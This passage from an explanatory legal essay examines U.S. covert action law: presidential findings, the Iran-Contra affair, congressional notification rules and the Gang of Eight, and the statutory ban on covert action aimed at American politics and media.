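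Cumming says that Congress repealed the 1974 amendment in 1980. Congress did cut the number of committees receiving reports in 1980, but the CIA still needed a finding under the amendment until the 1991 act replaced it. By the mid-1980s, President Reagan's own orders also required him to approve every covert operation personally and in writing. These orders filled two of the gaps, but only as long as the President and his staff followed them.

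### The Iran-Contra findings

The U.S. Congress's *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) describes two secret operations. In one, the administration sold missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. In the other, it armed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, after Congress had cut off their military funding. The National Security Council staff ran both operations, and Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North managed them day to day.

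In the summer of 1985 Reagan authorized Israel to sell missiles to Iran without signing a finding, over the repeated objections of the Secretaries of State and Defense. Israel shipped 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September, and one hostage was released. In November Reagan authorized a shipment of 80 Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, of which Israel sent 18. No hostage was released. The CIA had helped with the flight, so the 1974 law required a presidential finding, and the agency had no signed one.

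On December 5, 1985, Reagan signed a finding that purported to authorize the November shipment after the fact. It described a plain exchange of arms for hostages and did not mention better relations with Iran, another reason officials had given for the sales. John Poindexter, who had just become national security adviser, destroyed the finding about a year later. He testified that it would have embarrassed the President politically.

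Reagan signed another finding on January 6, 1986, for more shipments. The CIA's general counsel then warned that letting Israel sell its American-made weapons might violate the Arms Export Control Act, so the administration decided, on the Attorney General's advice, to ship the missiles itself. Reagan signed a new finding to that effect on January 17. It was in writing and preceded the sales it covered, but Reagan followed Poindexter's recommendation not to report the initiative to Congress. The committees thought their colleagues on the intelligence committees would probably have objected too if he had reported it. Congress learned of the sales in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine reported them.

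No finding covered the contra operation. Reagan and his staff secretly raised $34 million from other countries. North ran the supply effort through a private company with its own airplanes, ship and Swiss bank accounts, which its owners called "the Enterprise". He also sent it part of the profit from the missile sales, with Poindexter's approval. Poindexter testified that he had kept this "diversion" from the President, which is the kind of plausible deniability the Church Committee had condemned eleven years earlier. North said he had assumed the President knew.

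The Iran-Contra committees admitted that their record was incomplete because North and Poindexter had destroyed documents and William Casey, the director of the CIA, had died. They concluded that if Reagan had not known what his advisers were doing, he should have. The Church Committee had reached much the same conclusion about Eisenhower and Kennedy. Congress had passed a law between the two investigations to put the President's decision on the record, but investigators were still arguing about what a President ought to have known.

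### What a finding must contain now

In a 1987 directive, Reagan banned retroactive findings and again required written ones. As Cumming notes, a President can revoke a directive without asking Congress. Congress therefore put both rules into the 1991 act, along with several others. The rules are now in section 3093(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, and nearly all of them correspond to something that went wrong in 1985 or 1986.

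Before approving a covert action, the President must determine that the country needs it to pursue "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and that it is important to national security. The 1974 law required only that the action be important to national security. Under the newer wording, the President must also have an objective that others can recognize, although this requirement is easy to meet, and freeing hostages would probably satisfy it.

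A finding must be in writing. If the United States must act before one can be prepared, someone must record the President's decision when he makes it and turn that record into a written finding within 48 hours. This deadline applies only to the written finding. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill that would have required Presidents to notify the intelligence committees within 48 hours if they had not done so beforehand, but the House never took it up.

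Except in such emergencies, a finding may not authorize any part of a covert action that has already occurred. A President who orders an emergency rescue at midnight can sign the finding the next afternoon, but he can't do what Reagan did on December 5, when he signed a finding for missiles shipped in November. A late finding can authorize only later actions, and anything the President's subordinates have already done remains unauthorized.

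Each finding must also list every agency that may fund the action or take a significant part in it. People from outside the CIA who take part must follow either the CIA's rules or their own agency's written rules. These requirements respond to North, who did from the White House what Congress had forbidden the CIA to do. A President who wanted the National Security Council's staff to run a covert action today would have to name the staff in the written finding.

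A finding must disclose any planned use of third parties, a rule that responds to the use of Israel, the foreign donors and the Enterprise. It is weaker than the rule on agencies because the finding need not name the third parties, so a committee chairman might read that one would be involved without learning who it was.

A finding may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute, so a President can't use one to override the Arms Export Control Act or a ban on spending. But the President's own lawyers decide, at least at first, whether a plan is legal, and in January 1986 the Attorney General responded to a legal obstacle with a different way to ship the missiles. The rule doesn't bar violations of foreign law. It could hardly do so, since covert action can involve bribing an official or blowing up a bridge, which are crimes nearly everywhere.

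Section 3094(c) supports these requirements by banning any spending on a covert action, or any order to spend, before the President has issued a finding. The ban is much wider than the one in the Hughes-Ryan Amendment because it applies to the whole government and covers money "otherwise available to" an agency as well as appropriated funds. It is arguable whether the ban would reach a fund like the Enterprise's. North directed the spending, which favors applying the ban, but a defense lawyer would reply that money in private Swiss accounts was never available to any agency.

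The Church Committee found little evidence that anyone considered the consequences of exposure before approving an operation. In 2014 Congress addressed this complaint by requiring the President to have a written response plan for each type of activity in a covert action, in case it becomes public without authorization.

### What a signature proves

A signed finding is good evidence that the President authorized something. It is also harder to destroy than it used to be, because the chairman of each intelligence committee must receive a signed copy. Poindexter could tear up the December 1985 finding because the administration had never intended to show it to Congress.

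The requirement also makes a missing document significant. The Church Committee found no record that Eisenhower had ordered Lumumba's death, which was consistent with both his innocence and a well-kept secret. If investigators today found a covert action without a finding, they would know it was unlawful, whether or not the President had wanted it. Officials can no longer claim that keeping no record was the proper procedure.

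Even with the requirement for a written finding, investigators might still not know whether the President was involved in an operation. No finding covered the diversion of money to the contras, and the congressional committees never settled whether Reagan knew about it. Written findings are therefore most useful as evidence about operations that officials conduct more or less by the rules, because officials who mean to hide an operation from Congress have good reason not to put a finding in writing.

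A President may sign a finding without taking it in. According to the encyclopedia entry *Iran-Contra Affair*, Reagan admitted signing the January 1986 finding but later claimed that he had never read it. If so, his signature was weak evidence that he had thought carefully about the decision. It still seems right to hold him responsible for the sales, because a President who signs a document that the law reserves to him alone has accepted the decision. Saying that he didn't read it is an admission of carelessness. Under the older system, he could have said that nobody had told him about the sales, and that might have been true.

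The President answers for a covert action to a small number of legislators, who can't discuss it in public. Congress never meant the finding to end deniability toward the outside world. Voters usually learn of a finding years later, if at all, unless a President discloses it. President Trump did so in October 2025, when he confirmed that he had authorized CIA action in Venezuela.

### How broad a finding can be

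If a finding is broad enough, a President can sign it without deciding much. The Church Committee had warned about this before written findings existed. It objected to the theory that approval of a general aim, such as keeping Allende out of office, justified whatever the CIA did to achieve it. The Committee thought that subordinates might take steps the President would have refused, or that a President might keep his instructions vague to avoid blame.

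The best-known example since then is the one President George W. Bush signed on September 17, 2001, six days after the terrorist attacks. People often call it a finding, but it was formally a memorandum of notification, which changes or extends an existing finding. It authorized the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a continuing, serious threat to Americans or were planning terrorist acts. Before that, the CIA had only limited authority to detain specific, named individuals. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in its later study of the CIA's detention program that the memorandum left the agency to decide whom to hold, on what evidence and for how long. The memorandum did not mention interrogation, but the CIA's harsh interrogation program grew out of the detentions it authorized.

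When Bush signed the document, he must have expected someone to question the prisoners, but the document doesn't show whether he expected the CIA to use force on them. Similarly, the Church Committee couldn't tell from Nixon's instructions whether he expected a kidnapping. A President's signature on a general authority proves only that he wanted the general activity it covers.

There is still a decent case for broad findings. In September 2001 nobody could have listed all the people the CIA would need to capture, and if the President had had to approve each capture, some of them might have escaped before he signed. A finding that lists every step would also be out of date as soon as the other side did something unexpected.

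Congress's answer is to require further notice as an operation develops. Under section 3093(d) the President must ensure that the legislators who receive findings get written notice of any significant change in a covert action, and of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. Congress included this duty in the 1991 act, and in 2010 it listed what the President must consider in deciding whether an undertaking is significant:

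- whether it involves a significant risk of loss of life;
- whether it requires an expansion of existing authorities;
- whether it uses significant money or other resources;
- whether the rules on intelligence funding separately require notice of it;
- whether it risks exposing intelligence sources or methods;
- whether its disclosure would foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations.

A program of harsh interrogation in secret prisons would surely meet the first and last of these criteria, and probably others. So under the current U.S. Code, a President could not properly treat such a program as a mere detail of a detention authority he had already reported.

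This only partly meets the objection. The President has to "consider" the six factors, but the law makes none of them decisive, and he makes the judgment himself. More importantly, section 3093(d) is about telling Congress and doesn't require the President to make a new determination about the undertaking or sign anything. An administration could comply by sending the committees a careful description of an operation the President has barely heard of. Congress would then know more, but the President's own responsibility would still rest on the original broad finding.

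The statute also sets no expiry date for findings. The Church Committee had objected to what it called "floating authorization". Richard Helms and William Harvey of the CIA had not told the agency's new director, John McCone, about a plot to kill Castro with the help of gangsters, partly because they thought his predecessor's approval was still valid. The committee wanted new officials to have the chance to review significant programs. A new President may review and cancel old findings, but section 3093 does not require him to, so an operation can continue under a finding signed by a President who left office years ago.

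### When officials ignore the requirement

Neither section 3093 nor the spending ban sets a penalty for violations. An official who runs a covert action without a finding acts unlawfully, but a prosecutor would have to bring charges under another law.

The Iran-Contra committees listed the lack of a finding for the contra operation among the ways officials had disregarded laws and orders, along with false statements to Congress, which can be felonies. By the time the committees reported, two of North's fund-raisers had pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the Treasury by misusing a tax-exempt charity. Juries later convicted North and Poindexter of offenses that included obstructing Congress or helping to do so, but appeals courts threw out those convictions. The committees held Reagan ultimately responsible, but he served out his term.

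A criminal penalty might not have changed much, because the President appoints the Attorney General and can pardon anyone convicted. A penalty might even make officials more eager to call an operation something other than covert action, since the definition leaves them room to try. The realistic sanctions for a President are political. Congress can refuse funding or, at the extreme, impeach him, but it must first find out about the operation.

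The spending ban probably matters more to the people who work for the President than to the President himself. A CIA lawyer or finance officer who releases money without a finding personally breaks the law, even if never prosecuted, and so has good reason to ask for the signed document. The December 1985 finding came about in roughly this way. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the CIA's general counsel produced it, and the CIA used it to justify the shipment. The document was improper, but someone at the agency plainly thought the CIA needed one. This pressure works only if an operation passes through people who will ask for a finding. North relied mostly on a private company, whose pilots and bankers had no reason to care whether the President had signed one.

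## Which members of Congress are told, when, and what they can do

The President must report a covert action to Congress after approving it. The present rules date from a 1980 law that required the heads of the intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The law allowed the President to limit advance notice of the most sensitive operations to eight members of Congress. If he gave no advance notice, he had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion". Congress rewrote the law in 1991 and tightened it in 2010, but kept all three provisions.

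The 1991 act made the President himself responsible for seeing that the committees are informed. The Senate Intelligence Committee reasoned that he has authority over every agency and may know of activities that agency heads do not. This duty is now in section 3091 of Title 50, *General congressional oversight provisions*. Under the same section, he does not need the committees' approval, so a covert action can lawfully go ahead even if every member who is told of it objects.

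### Written notice before the action begins

Ordinarily, the President must ensure that the House and Senate intelligence committees receive a written report of the finding as soon as possible after he approves it and before the action starts. The chairman of each committee also gets a signed copy of the finding.

The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted early notice so that members could advise the President. It wrote that their advice has to replace the public and congressional debate that normally comes before a major step in foreign policy. A President who waits until the last moment to report an action defeats that purpose but doesn't break the law, because section 3093 sets no minimum interval between the report and the action.

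The 48-hour limit in the U.S. Code applies only to putting an oral decision into a written finding, though people sometimes mistake it for the deadline for telling Congress. If the President orders an emergency operation by telephone at midnight on Monday, the written finding must exist by midnight on Wednesday. In 1991 the Senate committee expected that the President might report such a decision to Congress orally and send the signed copy later. Since 2010 the ordinary rule has required a written report, so a telephone call to the chairmen no longer satisfies it.

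### The Gang of Eight

The President may limit notice of a finding to the Gang of Eight, plus any other congressional leaders he chooses, if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". Congress's conferees explained in 1991 that they meant this option for operations so sensitive, or so dangerous to the people involved, that as few people as possible should know. They expected the President to restrict knowledge just as tightly within the executive branch, but they did not write this into the statute. It is hard to see why an operation known to several hundred officials should be kept from the rest of the intelligence committees.

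A limited report brings further duties under the U.S. Code:

1. The President must give a written statement of his reasons for limiting access.
2. He must tell all the other members of the intelligence committees that the smaller group has received a finding, and give them a general description of it. The description need only be as full as his reasons for secrecy allow.
3. He must keep a record of which members received the finding and on what date.
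4. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to every member of both committees or send the Gang of Eight a new statement that the limit is still essential.

Each new statement starts another 180-day period. If the President first gave his reasons on January 10, 2027, he would have to reconsider by July 9. If he renewed the limit that day, the next deadline would be January 5, 2028. He can renew the limit as often as he wants. Only the small group receives the new statements, and it has no power to overrule them, so access to a finding could stay limited to eight members for as long as the operation lasts.

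The Gang of Eight is easily confused with the "Gang of Four", the chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence committees. DeVine describes briefings to these four as an informal custom with no basis in statute. The executive branch uses these briefings mostly for sensitive intelligence collection programs and gives them orally, with no notes. A President who told only these four about a covert action would not meet the requirements for a limited report, because the statute also lists the four party leaders.

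### Notice afterwards, and what "timely" means

If the President has reported a finding to neither the committees nor the Gang of Eight, he must fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice. The statute imposes this duty only when he has done neither, although DeVine attaches it to Gang of Eight reports. The Senate committee thought, however, that a President could limit late notice to the Gang of Eight.

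Nobody has settled how late a timely notice may be. The argument began with President Reagan's missile sales to Iran, which came to light in November 1986. The following month Charles Cooper, of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, defended the delay in the Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986). His argument goes roughly like this:

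1. The Constitution gives the President the executive power, which includes conducting foreign relations except where the text gives a share to Congress.
2. Secret negotiations and intelligence operations are at the core of that power, and the President may also act on his own to protect Americans abroad.
3. A statute that took away this power would be void. An unclear statute should therefore be read to leave the President as much discretion as its words allow.
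4. "Timely" is unclear. Congress also let the President withhold prior notice, which would be pointless if he had to reveal the operation halfway through.
5. He may therefore wait until disclosure would no longer threaten the operation's success.

Cooper concluded that the President had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress. The fourth step has some force, since a leak can ruin an operation in its third month as easily as in its first. But it lets the President wait longest to disclose the longest operations, where advice from Congress could still do some good. Reagan had already kept quiet for ten months after signing the main finding, and on Cooper's reading he could have stayed quiet until the effort ended.

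The legislative record of the 1980 law gives Cooper's position little support. Senator Walter Huddleston, the bill's sponsor, told the Senate that a President might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice, but could not claim it to withhold timely notice. Stansfield Turner, then director of the CIA, had testified that the executive should generally tell Congress about long-term activities at the start. Cooper quoted both men, but replied that the views of individual legislators could not settle a constitutional dispute, that Turner had said only "generally", and that the bill Turner was discussing had never passed.

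Cooper's constitutional premises are also open to dispute. He relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the President the "sole organ" of the nation in international relations. But the President was acting under a statute there, so the Court arguably did not need to decide what he could do against Congress's wishes. Cooper acknowledged this objection in a footnote and rejected it. He also noted that he had written under urgent time pressure and had not tried to cover all the arguments on both sides.

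Both intelligence committees strongly disagreed with the opinion, and in 1989 the Senate committee asked the new President, George H. W. Bush, to reject it. He did not fully reject it, but he wrote to the committees that he expected to give prior notice in almost every case and to give notice "within a few days" in the rest. If he ever waited longer, he wrote, he would be relying on his powers under the Constitution.

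In 1991 Congress kept the words "in a timely fashion" and added no deadline. The conferees wrote that keeping the phrase did not mean they accepted Cooper's reading, and that they understood it to mean notice within a few days, as Bush had promised. But they conceded that if the Constitution lets a President wait longer, no statute can take that power away, and that only the courts could decide whether it does. Congress also removed a clause from the 1980 law that made the duty to inform the committees subject to the President's constitutional authorities. Cooper had drawn on that clause, and the Senate committee thought such language encouraged evasion.

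In his statement on signing the act, Bush (1991) welcomed the absence of new restrictions on timing. He also maintained that nothing in the act could reduce his constitutional authority to withhold information whose disclosure could significantly impair foreign relations or national security.

Each side therefore kept its constitutional position, but the committees gained a stronger claim to prompt notice. "Within a few days" is now the best reading of "timely" in the statute, because the President had offered that reading and Congress adopted it. Bush's letters don't bind later Presidents, but a President who stays silent for months can hardly defend the delay as "timely", as Cooper did for Reagan. He would have to claim that the Constitution lets him disregard the requirement.

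### When an operation changes

The President must also give written notice of any "significant change" or "significant undertaking", under the same rules as the original finding. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, a significant change widens what the finding authorizes, while a significant undertaking is a major step that the finding already allows. If a finding authorizes only radios and money for a rebel army, sending anti-aircraft missiles is a significant change. If the finding already covers weapons of every kind, the first shipment of missiles is probably a significant undertaking.

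In judging whether a step is significant, the President must consider six factors that Congress listed in 2010, including risk to life, cost and likely diplomatic damage. Several of these would apply to the missiles, but probably none would apply to another crate of radios.

Between such notices, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the agencies involved must keep the committees fully and currently informed about the operation, including any significant failure. The President must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and any corrective action. The Senate committee accepted that the President might first need time to find out whether a violation had probably occurred.

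### The 2010 changes and the law since

Before October 2010, a President who limited a finding to the Gang of Eight had to explain why, but not in writing, and he never had to reconsider the limit. The other committee members had no right to know the finding existed. Congress changed all these rules in the 2010 intelligence authorization act, which also added the six factors and required reports of findings to be in writing. The act made clear that committees asking for information about a covert action are entitled to its legal basis.

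These changes make it harder for a President to forget about a restriction or later deny imposing it, but he can still impose one. He decides what counts as an extraordinary circumstance and how much to put in the general description. Congress also did not change the word "timely", so the dispute with the Justice Department has not changed since 1991.

The rules have hardly changed since. In 2014 Congress added the requirement for a plan in case of exposure, and the most recent amendment listed in the U.S. Code, from December 2023, corrects a single word. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes that year's intelligence authorization act, and none of its section headings concerns findings or notice of covert action. A related provision gave the CIA's director 180 days to define "novel and significant" expenditures and issue written guidance for reporting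 them to Congress on time. Such reports could help the committees notice an unusual operation through its spending, but the provision doesn't alter sections 3091 or 3093.

In 2026, Congress was considering two intelligence authorization bills for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full Senate in May, and none of the bill's headings mention covert action notices. The House committee approved its version in July, and ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that it contained "expanded oversight authorities". Neither bill seems to have become law by late November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of that month's draft spending bill, still referred to the wider defense authorization for 2027 by its bill number.

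### What informed members can do

A member's simplest option is to object. Members of the Gang of Eight can raise concerns directly with the President, who is free to ignore them but may well listen to a warning from the leaders of both parties, particularly if he will need their votes on something else.

Under section 3093(b), agencies must give either intelligence committee any material about a covert action that it requests for its work, including the legal basis. This right belongs to the committees, so a single member of the Gang of Eight can't invoke it alone. There is an exception for "sensitive intelligence sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters". The Senate Intelligence Committee took the last phrase to cover matters such as the operational details of military deployments, which it does not routinely need. Under section 3091, an agency can't justify withholding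 material by arguing that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. It can presumably still withhold an agent's name for fear of a further leak, but it would struggle to justify withholding a legal opinion on that ground.

Committees can also negotiate for better notification. After the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbors, the leaders of the Senate committee signed an informal agreement in 1984 with William Casey, the agency's director, on how he would report covert actions. The two sides extended these "Casey Accords" in 1986 (Cumming, Congressional Research Service, 2006). For most of that year, the administration hid its missile sales to Iran from the same committee. Since 2010, the President and the committees have each had to put their notification procedures in writing.

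Congress's strongest power is its control of funding, which it can use without revealing the operation. It authorizes intelligence spending through a classified schedule that has the force of law, so members can cut a program by changing a secret figure and then voting on a public bill that refers to the schedule. Section 3094 forbids agencies to spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds.

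But this takes time, and an operation may be over before the next budget. The CIA also has a Reserve for Contingencies, which can pay for operations that arise during the year. The director must notify Congress before using it. Cooper admitted that this rule, "if read literally", could require advance notice every time the reserve paid for a covert action, but he argued that it should not be read that way. He also denied that Congress could provide money on the condition that the President surrender his discretion in foreign affairs. The Senate committee disagreed, saying that Congress may refuse to fund covert actions or set conditions on the funds. Congress does seem to have at least the power to refuse funds outright, since no agency can spend money that Congress hasn't provided.

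Congress can also pass a law forbidding an operation, as it did when it cut off military aid to the contras. The President can veto such a bill, and members may find it hard to win votes for a ban without explaining in public what they want to ban. Senators, unlike House members, can delay or vote against the President's nominees, including his choice to lead the CIA. Delaying a nominee can be a good way to get documents, because a single senator can cause considerable delay without saying exactly why.

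Section 3091 requires each chamber to have rules that protect classified information given to its members. It also requires the intelligence committees to alert their own chamber, or another committee, to any intelligence matter that needs its attention. A committee can therefore raise a problem with colleagues under those rules, but a lone member who thinks an operation is a mistake can't tell voters about it without breaking the rules.

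Members of the Gang of Eight are worse placed to judge an operation than committee members who receive an ordinary report. Critics quoted by DeVine complain that the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with other members of their committees. A party leader with many other duties may have to judge a complicated operation after hearing about it once. Defenders reply that secrecy protects operations while they are under way, and that the members still have access to the President and the power to withhold money. But that power is limited, because the eight can't cut a budget without the votes of colleagues who have seen, at most, a general description of the operation.

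Much of this isolation seems to come from custom. DeVine found no statutory provision that restricts whether or how the chairs and senior minority members share what they hear with the rest of their committees, or that governs access for staff with security clearances. A chairman who insisted on bringing a lawyer would therefore not be breaking the notification statute, but the executive branch controls the briefing and could respond by telling him less.

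## The ban on covert action aimed at American politics

Most of the law on covert action concerns procedure, but one rule limits its purpose. Section 3093(f) of Title 50 forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". A President can't waive this rule with a finding, nor can the intelligence committees waive it by agreeing to an operation. But the rule would not have stopped most of the abuses that form its background, and it doesn't cover secret propaganda by the armed forces.

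### From the 1947 act to the 1991 ban

When Congress created the CIA, some members feared that it might become a secret police force. The National Security Act of 1947 therefore denied the agency "police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions". The Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed to investigate the CIA's activities inside the United States, later concluded in its legal analysis that everything the CIA does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. The 1947 restriction is still law, in section 3036 of Title 50, but it applies only to the CIA and doesn't mention propaganda.

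Presidents later addressed influence operations by executive order. President Carter's 1978 order defined "special activities", then the official term for covert action, as activities "conducted abroad", and did not mention American politics. Executive Order 12333, as issued in 1981, no longer required the activities themselves to take place abroad, as long as they supported foreign policy objectives there. It added that special activities "are not intended to influence" American politics, opinion, policies or media.

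Those words in the 1981 order were part of a definition, so they did not quite forbid anything. Read literally, they meant that a secret operation aimed at Americans was not a special activity and was therefore exempt from the order's rules for special activities. Congress fixed this in 1991 by enacting a direct prohibition. The statute forbids conducting such an operation at all, so officials can violate it even if they never ask for a finding. U.S. Congress's *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* describes the ban more narrowly, as a limit on what a finding may authorize. The current text of *Executive Order 12333* repeats the prohibition in a section of its own and also forbids intelligence agencies to ask anyone else to do what the order prohibits.

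### What the CIA had done at home

In February 1967, *Ramparts*, a California magazine, exposed the CIA's funding of the National Student Association, a national federation of student governments. The CIA had paid for much of the association's international work since the early 1950s so that American students could compete with Soviet-backed groups at meetings abroad. It sent the money through private foundations. Some of the association's officers knew the money came from the CIA, but most members did not.

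The Church Committee later found that the practice went well beyond students. It examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 made between 1963 and 1966 by 164 foundations, excluding the three largest, and found that at least 108 of the grants involved CIA money. In March 1967 President Johnson accepted a panel's recommendation that no federal agency should secretly fund American educational or voluntary organizations.

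That August, the CIA began Operation CHAOS to find out whether foreign governments were behind American protest movements. Over six years it compiled about 13,000 files, including 7,200 on American citizens, and indexed the names of more than 300,000 people and organizations, according to the Rockefeller Commission. Time's *Rocky's Probe* reported that the operation eventually had 52 full-time employees and about 30 part-time agents, and that its chief reported directly to Richard Helms, the CIA director. The agency had the power to look for foreign contacts, but some recruits joined American protest groups to establish a cover story before going overseas, and they reported on the groups' domestic activities during that time. The CIA ended the operation in 1974.

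The Church Committee found that the CIA also had secret relationships with about 50 American journalists or employees of American news organizations until early 1976. In February 1976 the CIA announced that it would no longer pay or contract with correspondents accredited to American news organizations. The committee said this would end fewer than half of those relationships.

CIA propaganda written for foreigners sometimes also reached Americans. In 1965 an American publisher brought out *The Penkovskiy Papers*, supposedly the journal of a Soviet officer who had spied for the West. The Church Committee found that people working knowingly with the CIA had prepared the book from real case material. In 1970, during its campaign against Salvador Allende in Chile, the CIA noted with satisfaction in an internal report on its propaganda that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had carried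 some of it. More may come out about this period. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directs the CIA to prioritize declassifying the Church Committee's archives, which became eligible for release in October.

Section 3093(f) would have prohibited little of this. CHAOS mainly collected information, so it was not covert action, and the better objection to it is that the CIA was performing an internal security function. The payments to students deceived Americans, but their purpose was to influence meetings abroad. Executive Order 12333 separately restricts secret participation in American organizations on behalf of an intelligence agency. It generally requires the participant to tell "appropriate officials of the organization", and some of the student association's officers already knew. The Chilean propaganda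 comes closest to what the section prohibits, because the CIA seems to have welcomed the American coverage and may have wanted it.

### What the ban covers

The ban depends on what officials intend. The Senate Intelligence Committee recognized in 1991 that the American media might report on operations meant to have their effect abroad, but it wanted to prevent any covert action intended to influence American politics, whether the events took place "inside or outside the United States". For example, the CIA could not stage a border incident between two foreign countries to persuade Congress to send troops, even if everyone who took part was overseas.

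The ban applies even if influencing Americans is not an operation's main purpose. The exception for intelligence collection depends on an activity's "primary purpose", but Congress put no such limit in the ban. An operation designed mostly to weaken a foreign government, and partly to win a vote in the Senate, is therefore probably illegal.

The ban covers only covert action, which by definition is meant to influence conditions abroad. A secret government effort to change American opinion on a purely domestic matter, such as a tax bill, is not covert action and so does not violate section 3093(f). The ban therefore matters only when an operation has targets both abroad and at home. Without it, a President could sign a finding for a propaganda campaign in Europe that was also meant to reach American voters, and cite the European part as the foreign policy objective.

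The ban also covers action intended to influence American "media". Suppose the CIA pays a reporter at an American news agency to write a false story because foreign editors trust that agency. The CIA wants only foreigners to believe the story, but it intends to influence what an American news organization publishes. The words of the statute seem to forbid this even if no American reads the story. If the CIA pays a foreign newspaper instead, and the American news agency picks up the story unprompted, there is no violation.

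A covert action is supposed to carry out the President's policy, so the ban on influencing "policies" can't make it illegal merely for supporting that policy. The word makes more sense as a protection for people who are still deciding. For example, officials who opposed a treaty would be trying to influence American policy by covert action if they secretly arranged an incident abroad to get the Secretary of State to abandon the talks.

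People outside the government cannot easily enforce the ban. Readers whom the CIA has deceived are unlikely to find out. If they did, they would have to show a court that they were personally harmed, probably without access to classified files. Neither section 3093 nor Executive Order 12333 gives them a right to sue. Agency lawyers apply the ban when they review a proposed finding, and the intelligence committees can object if they notice a problem. Both are more likely to catch an operation whose planners openly list American opinion as a target than one whose planners have learned to leave it out.

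### The Office of Public Diplomacy

The best-documented campaign of secret domestic influence after the Church Committee came from the State Department. In 1983 the department set up an Office of Public Diplomacy to persuade the public and Congress to support more money for President Reagan's policy in Central America, including aid to the contras. Walter Raymond, a CIA propaganda specialist who had moved to the National Security Council staff, coordinated the wider effort. He resigned from the CIA that year and later testified that he wanted to avoid any question about the agency's involvement. The 1947 restriction applied to the CIA and did not prevent a former CIA officer from doing similar work at the White House.

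The office mostly made its case openly, but it sometimes hid its role. The Comptroller General, head of Congress's auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated at the request of members of Congress. GAO's *B-229069* (1987) describes an article about Nicaragua's arms build-up that *The Wall Street Journal* published on March 11, 1985. The newspaper identified the author as a history professor and former Air Force officer but did not mention that he was also a paid consultant to the office, whose staff had worked extensively on the piece.

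In a memorandum two days later, the office told the White House communications director about the article and added, "Officially, this office had no role in its preparation." The memorandum listed five "white propaganda" operations, although propagandists normally use "white" for material whose source is open. One consultant was writing articles for *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* that Nicaraguan opposition leaders would sign. The office was also using a "cut-out", or intermediary, to arrange an opposition leader's visits to news organizations.

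The Comptroller General ruled in September 1987 that this was illegal "covert propaganda". The decision rested on a spending restriction that barred the State Department from using its appropriations for "publicity or propaganda purposes not authorized by the Congress". It did not address the law on covert action. GAO could not work out how much money the office had misspent, because the office's files did not separate these operations from legitimate work, so it did not try to recover any. It found no violation of a separate criminal statute on lobbying with public money, and knew of no prosecution under that statute. GAO's *B-211373.2* (1988) added that lending the office staff from the U.S. Information Agency, which ran American broadcasting and cultural programs abroad, may have broken another law that barred that agency from trying to influence opinion at home.

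Section 3093(f) might not have covered the office even if the ban had existed then. The office was trying to change votes in Washington, and Congress would then have funded the contras through an open vote, so its work is more naturally read as domestic persuasion than as covert action. One could argue, however, that the office's articles were meant to influence Nicaragua by keeping the contras supplied, which would make them part of a covert action aimed partly at Americans.

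### Other limits on secret influence at home

The appropriations ban fits such cases better because it does not require a foreign target. In *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005), GAO found that the Education Department had violated the ban by paying a commentator to discuss the No Child Left Behind Act without making sure that his audience knew of the payment. GAO asks mainly whether the agency has hidden its role from the people it is trying to persuade. An agency may publish one-sided articles under its own name without engaging in covert propaganda or covert action.

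The appropriations ban also has a somewhat better enforcement mechanism, because GAO can examine an agency's files and publish what it finds. GAO persuaded the State Department to declassify the 1985 memorandum. But it can't punish anyone, and the CIA has long resisted its audits, so GAO is least useful against the agency that section 3093(f) mostly concerns.

The FBI, unlike the CIA, has internal security functions, so its limits come from elsewhere. From 1956 to 1971 it secretly tried to disrupt American political groups through a set of programs called COINTELPRO, using methods such as anonymous letters and planted news stories. The Church Committee counted more than 2,000 such actions. They were plainly meant to influence American politics, but they would not be covert action today because they were aimed at conditions inside the country. The Constitution restrains the FBI, as do guidelines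 that the Attorney General first issued in 1976 and can revise. Executive Order 12333 makes an exception for the FBI, whose undercover agents may influence an American organization during a lawful investigation. Other agencies may generally do so only if the group consists mostly of foreigners and seems to be acting for a foreign power.

### A false story that Americans will read

Suppose the CIA wants to bring down a foreign defense minister who is selling missiles to a hostile government. Under a finding, it pays a newspaper editor in the minister's capital to report, falsely, that the minister keeps bribes in a Swiss bank. The newspaper has an English-language website, and the CIA's planners are certain that American sites will repeat the story within hours.

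The operation is legal under the Senate committee's explanation, because its purpose is to ruin the minister in his own country and reaching American readers is a side effect. But lawyers sometimes use "intended" more broadly. In tort law, American courts generally treat a person as intending any result he is substantially certain to cause. By that standard, the story and nearly all covert propaganda on the internet would be illegal.

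The narrower reading is probably right, because the committee wrote of an operation's "purpose" and plainly expected some American coverage. But that reading protects Americans less than it did in 1991, because planners can now count on a story in a foreign newspaper reaching the United States, whereas then it might do so if a correspondent noticed it.

A useful test is whether the planners would consider the operation a complete success if no American ever saw the story. If they would, the ban doesn't apply. The operation fails this test if they release the story just before the Senate votes on sanctions against the minister's country, or if they list American articles among the results they hope for, because influencing Americans is then one of their aims.

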